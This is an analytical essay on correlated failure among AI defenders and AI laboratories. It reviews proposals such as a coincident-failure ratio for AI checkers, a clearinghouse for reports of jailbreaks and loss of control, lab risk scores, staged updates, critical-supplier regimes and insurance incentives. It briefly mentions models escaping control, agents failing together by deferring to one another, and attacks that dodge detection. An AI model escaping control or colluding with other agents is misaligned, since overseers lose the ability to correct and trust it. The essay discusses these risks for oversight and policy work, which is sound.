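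Even a complete list of dependencies would not show whether two different models miss the same flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a test of this for software, where AI models now write code, defend it and look for flaws in it. The test uses the coincident-failure ratio, which is a checking model's miss rate on flaws in the writing model's code, divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. Suppose the writing model puts a flaw in 20% of its programs, and the checking model misses 10% of the independent flaws. If the two models fail independently, 2% of programs are released with an undetected flaw. If the checking model misses 30% of the flaws in the writing model's code, the ratio is 3 and 6% of programs are released with an undetected flaw.

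Ghanem lists six things that two models can share: training data, a parent model, a training procedure, surrounding tools, a method of checking, and a standard to check against. Switching providers mainly changes the training procedure, which fits the evidence that switching may not help much. Mathematical proofs and scanners with fixed rules don't share a language model's blind spots, but each covers only certain kinds of flaw. Neither can detect when the specification itself is wrong.

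The ratio can vary between kinds of flaw and change with every new version of a model, so Ghanem wants organisations to measure it separately for each kind and again after each update. Ghanem acknowledges that the idea of models failing together across all three jobs is an untested hypothesis.

The ratio would also be hard to use as a target. A checker that misses 1% of independent flaws would miss about ten in a test of 1,000, but chance alone could make that 5 or 16. A bad checker can also have a good ratio. A checker that misses 10% of both sets of flaws has a ratio of 1, the figure for independent failures. It is much worse than a checker that misses 1% of the independent flaws and 4% of the writer's, which has a ratio of 4. An authority that rewarded low ratios would repeat a weakness of the proposal to charge banks for moving together, since a bank could avoid that charge by gambling.

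Nagaraj and Lee point out that AI agents running on different models can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress. Testing the models alone would not detect this.

### A clearinghouse and three scores for AI laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the post-2008 banking rules to AI laboratories. The plan covers only the systems laboratories use internally for research, testing and production. Laboratories often use their most capable models in-house before releasing them, and few rules apply at that stage. Hospitals and software maintainers would benefit only indirectly, unless a later version also covered released products.

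One half of the plan is a reporting system:

1. A laboratory's testers, an outside researcher or a government institute discovers a problem. It might be a dangerous ability, a sign that a system is escaping control, a security breach or a hidden fault in a model's behaviour.
2. The finder sends a standard report to a government clearinghouse.
3. The clearinghouse judges how serious the problem is and passes it to one of four groups of defenders. They deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models.
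4. The group follows a plan agreed in advance, such as cutting the system off from the network.

The clearinghouse would also look for problems shared by several laboratories. For example, it would raise an alarm if the same type of jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) worked at two or more laboratories within one reporting period, a pattern no single laboratory could notice. Mehta concedes that the measurements needed to track such links do not yet exist, and that banking took decades to build its equivalent.

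The other half consists of three scores for each model. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C · A · R

C is the computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it can affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent that about 400 staff use. Its C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its A is about 0.70, but could be from 0.55 to 0.85 because the laboratory has disclosed only some of the agent's tools. Its R is about 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because the agent can write to a system that feeds production software. The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But Mehta uses the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵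 and puts the agent in that tier. A laboratory that hides information therefore gets stricter treatment.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time experts have spent attacking the model, with less weight for testers who lack independence or full access:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
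| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent is 412 hours short of the 1,000 it needs. The laboratory's own team would need another 1,373 hours to make up the difference, while the institute could do it in 412 if it had full access to the model. The score thus gives laboratories a reason to grant outsiders that access.

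The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how consistently a model follows its safety rules under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. The agent scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. Because it does badly on all three scores, the laboratory must restrict its network access, stop it from writing to the production system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

These scores are the equivalent of one Basel III mechanism, and Mehta finds counterparts for five more:

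| Basel III | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for models with worse scores |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | The strictest rules for the most important laboratories and computing suppliers |
| Countercyclical buffer | Tighter controls when AI abilities advance quickly, looser ones when they do not |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing use, safety tests and incidents |
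| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical expertise at the central bank | A government unit that can check laboratories' claims |

The scores have two weaknesses as a protection against joint failure. First, they assess each model separately, so two laboratories whose models have identical flaws can score the same as two whose models have nothing in common. Basel III's capital rules have much the same gap. Second, A and R are measured relative to the industry's leader, so they stay the same if every laboratory doubles its models' reach. Common exposure could therefore grow a great deal without raising anyone's ECAR. This makes the clearinghouse's search for matching problems the most important part of the plan for limiting joint failure, but it is also the least developed.

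Mehta lists seven ways the plan could fail. Laboratories might capture the regulator, or a government might abuse the clearinghouse. Compliance costs might shut out small developers. Countries might compete by offering looser rules. Strict rules might slow useful research or drive it underground. Laboratories might race to pass a threshold before tighter controls arrive. They might also improve their scores without becoming safer, and Mehta considers this the most important danger structurally.

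Banks did the same with their own risk models, and regulators responded with a floor that stops those models from cutting a bank's risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta similarly wants standard tables for assigning A and R, and would require each laboratory to publish both its own ECAR and the standard one.

All the thresholds and weights are illustrative, and nobody has tested the scores on a real system. Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could create false assurance, because AI has no balance sheet to audit and no market that constantly reprices a laboratory's risk. Mehta replies that pilot exercises should test the scores before anyone relies on them. In their current form, the scores are reasonable for a pilot but would be a poor basis for law.

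### What capital does that other reserves cannot

Mehta's buffers are tests and restrictions, not money. Nagaraj and Lee explain why AI agents can have no exact equivalent of bank capital. Capital works because a pound of it covers a pound of loss from any source. An AI agent might leak a password, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in the same session, and these harms have no common unit. The protections are not interchangeable either, since staff who review payments, for example, cannot restore deleted files. Some harm is also irreversible, so no reserve can repair it afterwards.

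Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the chance of detecting harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. The rest of the harm remains. With some invented figures:

| Harm | Detected in time | Repaired once detected | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed computers | 95% | 90% | 14.5% |
| Misdirected payment | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Stolen patient records | 100% | 0% | 100% |

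Averages like these can also mislead, because an attacker who increases the harm often makes detection harder too. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, only 3% of episodes involved an attack, but attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

The argument is convincing for stolen records but weaker for outages, where spare computers can provide much of the protection that capital gives a bank. It also leaves out that capital gives a bank's owners something to lose. Legal liability or an insurance excess could do the same for a software company's owners, even where money cannot undo the harm.

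### Fallbacks, staged updates and joint exercises

Spare capacity helps only if the fault that stops the main system leaves the spare one running. Suppose a hospital's main system fails in 2% of years, and its fallback has a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the hospital loses both in 0.2% of years. If half of the faults that stop the main system also stop the fallback, it loses both in 1.1% of years. Paper forms are slow, but they make a good fallback because few faults that stop a computer system also stop them.

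Form3, a British company that processes payments for banks, runs its service on several cloud providers at once so that payments can continue if one fails. But its customers all depend on Form3 itself. In November 2026 the Treasury put the company on its list of critical suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

Outside help can also run out in a joint failure. A repair firm that can restore five hospitals a day can easily handle two failures at once, but if a bad update stops 100 of its clients, the last one waits 20 days.

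A joint exercise could reveal early on whether defenders' emergency plans rely on the same outside help. An organiser could ask many defenders what they would do if their scanner turned malicious, then show them one another's answers. If 40 hospitals were counting on the same repair firm, they would find out without anyone having to map every dependency. The Bank of England's 2024 exercise exposed similar misplaced expectations among financial firms.

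The Bank of England is considering AI turmoil as one option for its next system-wide exercise but has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Officials worry that AI trading agents might all react to a shock in the same way, and that new models might expose weak cyber defences. Mehta proposes exercises for laboratories as well, such as an insider's attempted theft or an attack on the training process. Organisers would measure how long the clearinghouse took to sort the reports and how long the intruder kept access.

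Staged updates limit how many defenders a faulty release can reach. Ghanem would let AI systems install their own patches only if the patches go to a small group first and the system automatically restores the old version when something breaks. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and stopped after seeing the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed.

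A supplier could also spread each stage of an update across regions. If a region with ten hospitals can manage without two, the supplier should update no more than two of them at a time.

Staging delays security fixes, which the NCSC wants installed within hours, so the stages would have to be short. It also works best against faults that appear immediately. A tampered update that quietly steals passwords, as in the LiteLLM attack, could pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

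### Extra duties for the most depended-on suppliers

Financial authorities have started to supervise important suppliers directly, as the EU does under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers* reports that on 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities published the first list of critical technology suppliers, which now come under direct EU-level oversight.

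Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that the Treasury chooses the suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and that the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA supervise them jointly. The suppliers must manage risks to the services the financial system depends on, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that they must submit an annual self-assessment. The regulators can demand information, make rules and take enforcement action.

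The regime exists because many firms are exposed to the same suppliers. When those suppliers serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", the head of the FCA said in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

By late November 2026, the British list of critical third parties had nine names. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle companies joined in July, and BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 joined in November. None of them is solely an AI developer. Some of the cloud companies also sell access to AI models, but according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, so being on the list does not put a company's AI models as a whole under supervision.

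The Treasury could add an AI developer. It can act without a recommendation from the regulators, though it expects to choose only a small number of suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). In the EU, the supervisors said the companies on their first list provide everything from core infrastructure to business and data services. That description is broad enough to include AI, but it does not establish that any AI developer is supervised for its models.

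Both regimes protect only finance. The EU's AI Act covers AI in every sector, but it judges systemic risk mostly by a model's capabilities rather than by how many organisations depend on it. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" needed for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this threshold could miss smaller systems built into critical infrastructure. For example, a security model trained with 10²³ operations would fall far below it even if every hospital in Europe relied on the model.

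Hacker and colleagues want the law to recognise that less advanced models can also create systemic risk, and that several models can cause it by failing together. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators could apply a similar test to AI defenders by counting the hospitals or power companies that rely on a product.

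Free software is harder to regulate. A regulator can order Microsoft to report an incident, but volunteers who maintain a library may quit if they have to file annual self-assessments. Governments would probably do more good by paying for security reviews and backup maintainers.

### Insurance as a reason to differ

Unlike these measures, cyber insurance could give a defender a reason to choose an unusual product, because an insurer loses money directly when many clients fail together.

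Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients who each have about a 2% chance of a £1 million claim in a given year. The average cost is about £20 million a year however the claims arise, but the insurer's need for reserves varies enormously:

| Source of the risk | Money needed to pay all claims in 99.5% of years |
|---|---|
| Each client's own separate troubles | £32 million |
| Half from separate troubles, half from one product that all clients use | £1,000 million |
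| Half from separate troubles, half from ten products with 100 clients each | About £117 million |

If the insurer pays investors an extra 5% a year for money they could lose, having all clients on the same product costs it about £50 million a year, or £50,000 per client. Each client who moves to an unrelated product reduces the largest possible loss by £1 million, so the insurer could offer that client a discount of up to £50,000 a year. This is similar to Goodhart and Wagner's charge on similar banks, but no regulator has to set it.

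In practice the incentive could easily disappear. It depends on the insurer knowing which models and libraries each client's products use. To protect itself, the insurer could also exclude widespread failures from its policies, leaving clients with the loss. It might even require every client to install the same recommended tools to reduce ordinary claims, which would make clients more alike. Even a well-designed premium reflects only insured losses, so it would leave out much of the harm to patients when every hospital in a region closes.

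### Who would oversee decentralised defenders

Most of these measures work better if someone can see many defenders at once. Central banks can do this for banks, but AI defenders have no equivalent. Supporters of decentralised defence, such as Buterin, distrust central bodies because a central body's mistakes affect everyone. Mehta shares some of that worry. A government could use the clearinghouse to spy on laboratories, demand backdoors into their systems or punish those it dislikes. An attacker could also use a complete map of who depends on what to choose targets.

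One option is a body that measures how many defenders rely on the same model but leaves every decision to them. It could tell each hospital privately how many of its neighbours use the same model, and publish only totals. Its mistakes would do limited harm, and its records would be less dangerous if it kept no names. Some defenders would act on the information, such as a hospital that wants to stay open when its neighbours close.

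But information about overlap does not remove the externality. Valley and Coast became alike because each step made the bank that took it safer, and knowing about the overlap would not have changed that. Hospitals might also all switch from the most popular product to the second most popular and end up just as similar.

The other option is a regulator with real powers. Nagaraj and Lee find that when failures can spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage its failure would do to others. They argue that this justifies macroprudential regulation of cyber risk, and recommend limiting shared dependence on any one foundation model before trouble starts. Mehta would restrict what data such a regulator collects and how it uses them, let courts review its decisions, and make its powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

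A national regulator would still see only part of the system. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Banking manages cross-border risk through international standards that national supervisors apply, and Mehta proposes the same for AI. British and EU supervisors have already agreed to cooperate on critical suppliers.

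A strong regulator could also make defenders more alike. If it approved one monitoring tool, everyone would buy it. The regulator would do better to require a result, for instance that a hospital can keep treating patients for three days without its main security supplier, and let each hospital decide how.

The two answers can also be combined. A regulator could use compulsory powers on the few suppliers that many defenders share, while a separate body measured what the defenders have in common and advised them. The British regime for finance already does part of this by putting duties on nine suppliers and leaving financial firms responsible for their own choices. Extending it to the suppliers of hospitals and power companies would require much less central control than regulating every defender. This extension would make shared suppliers more reliable, but would do little to make defenders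 differ from one another.
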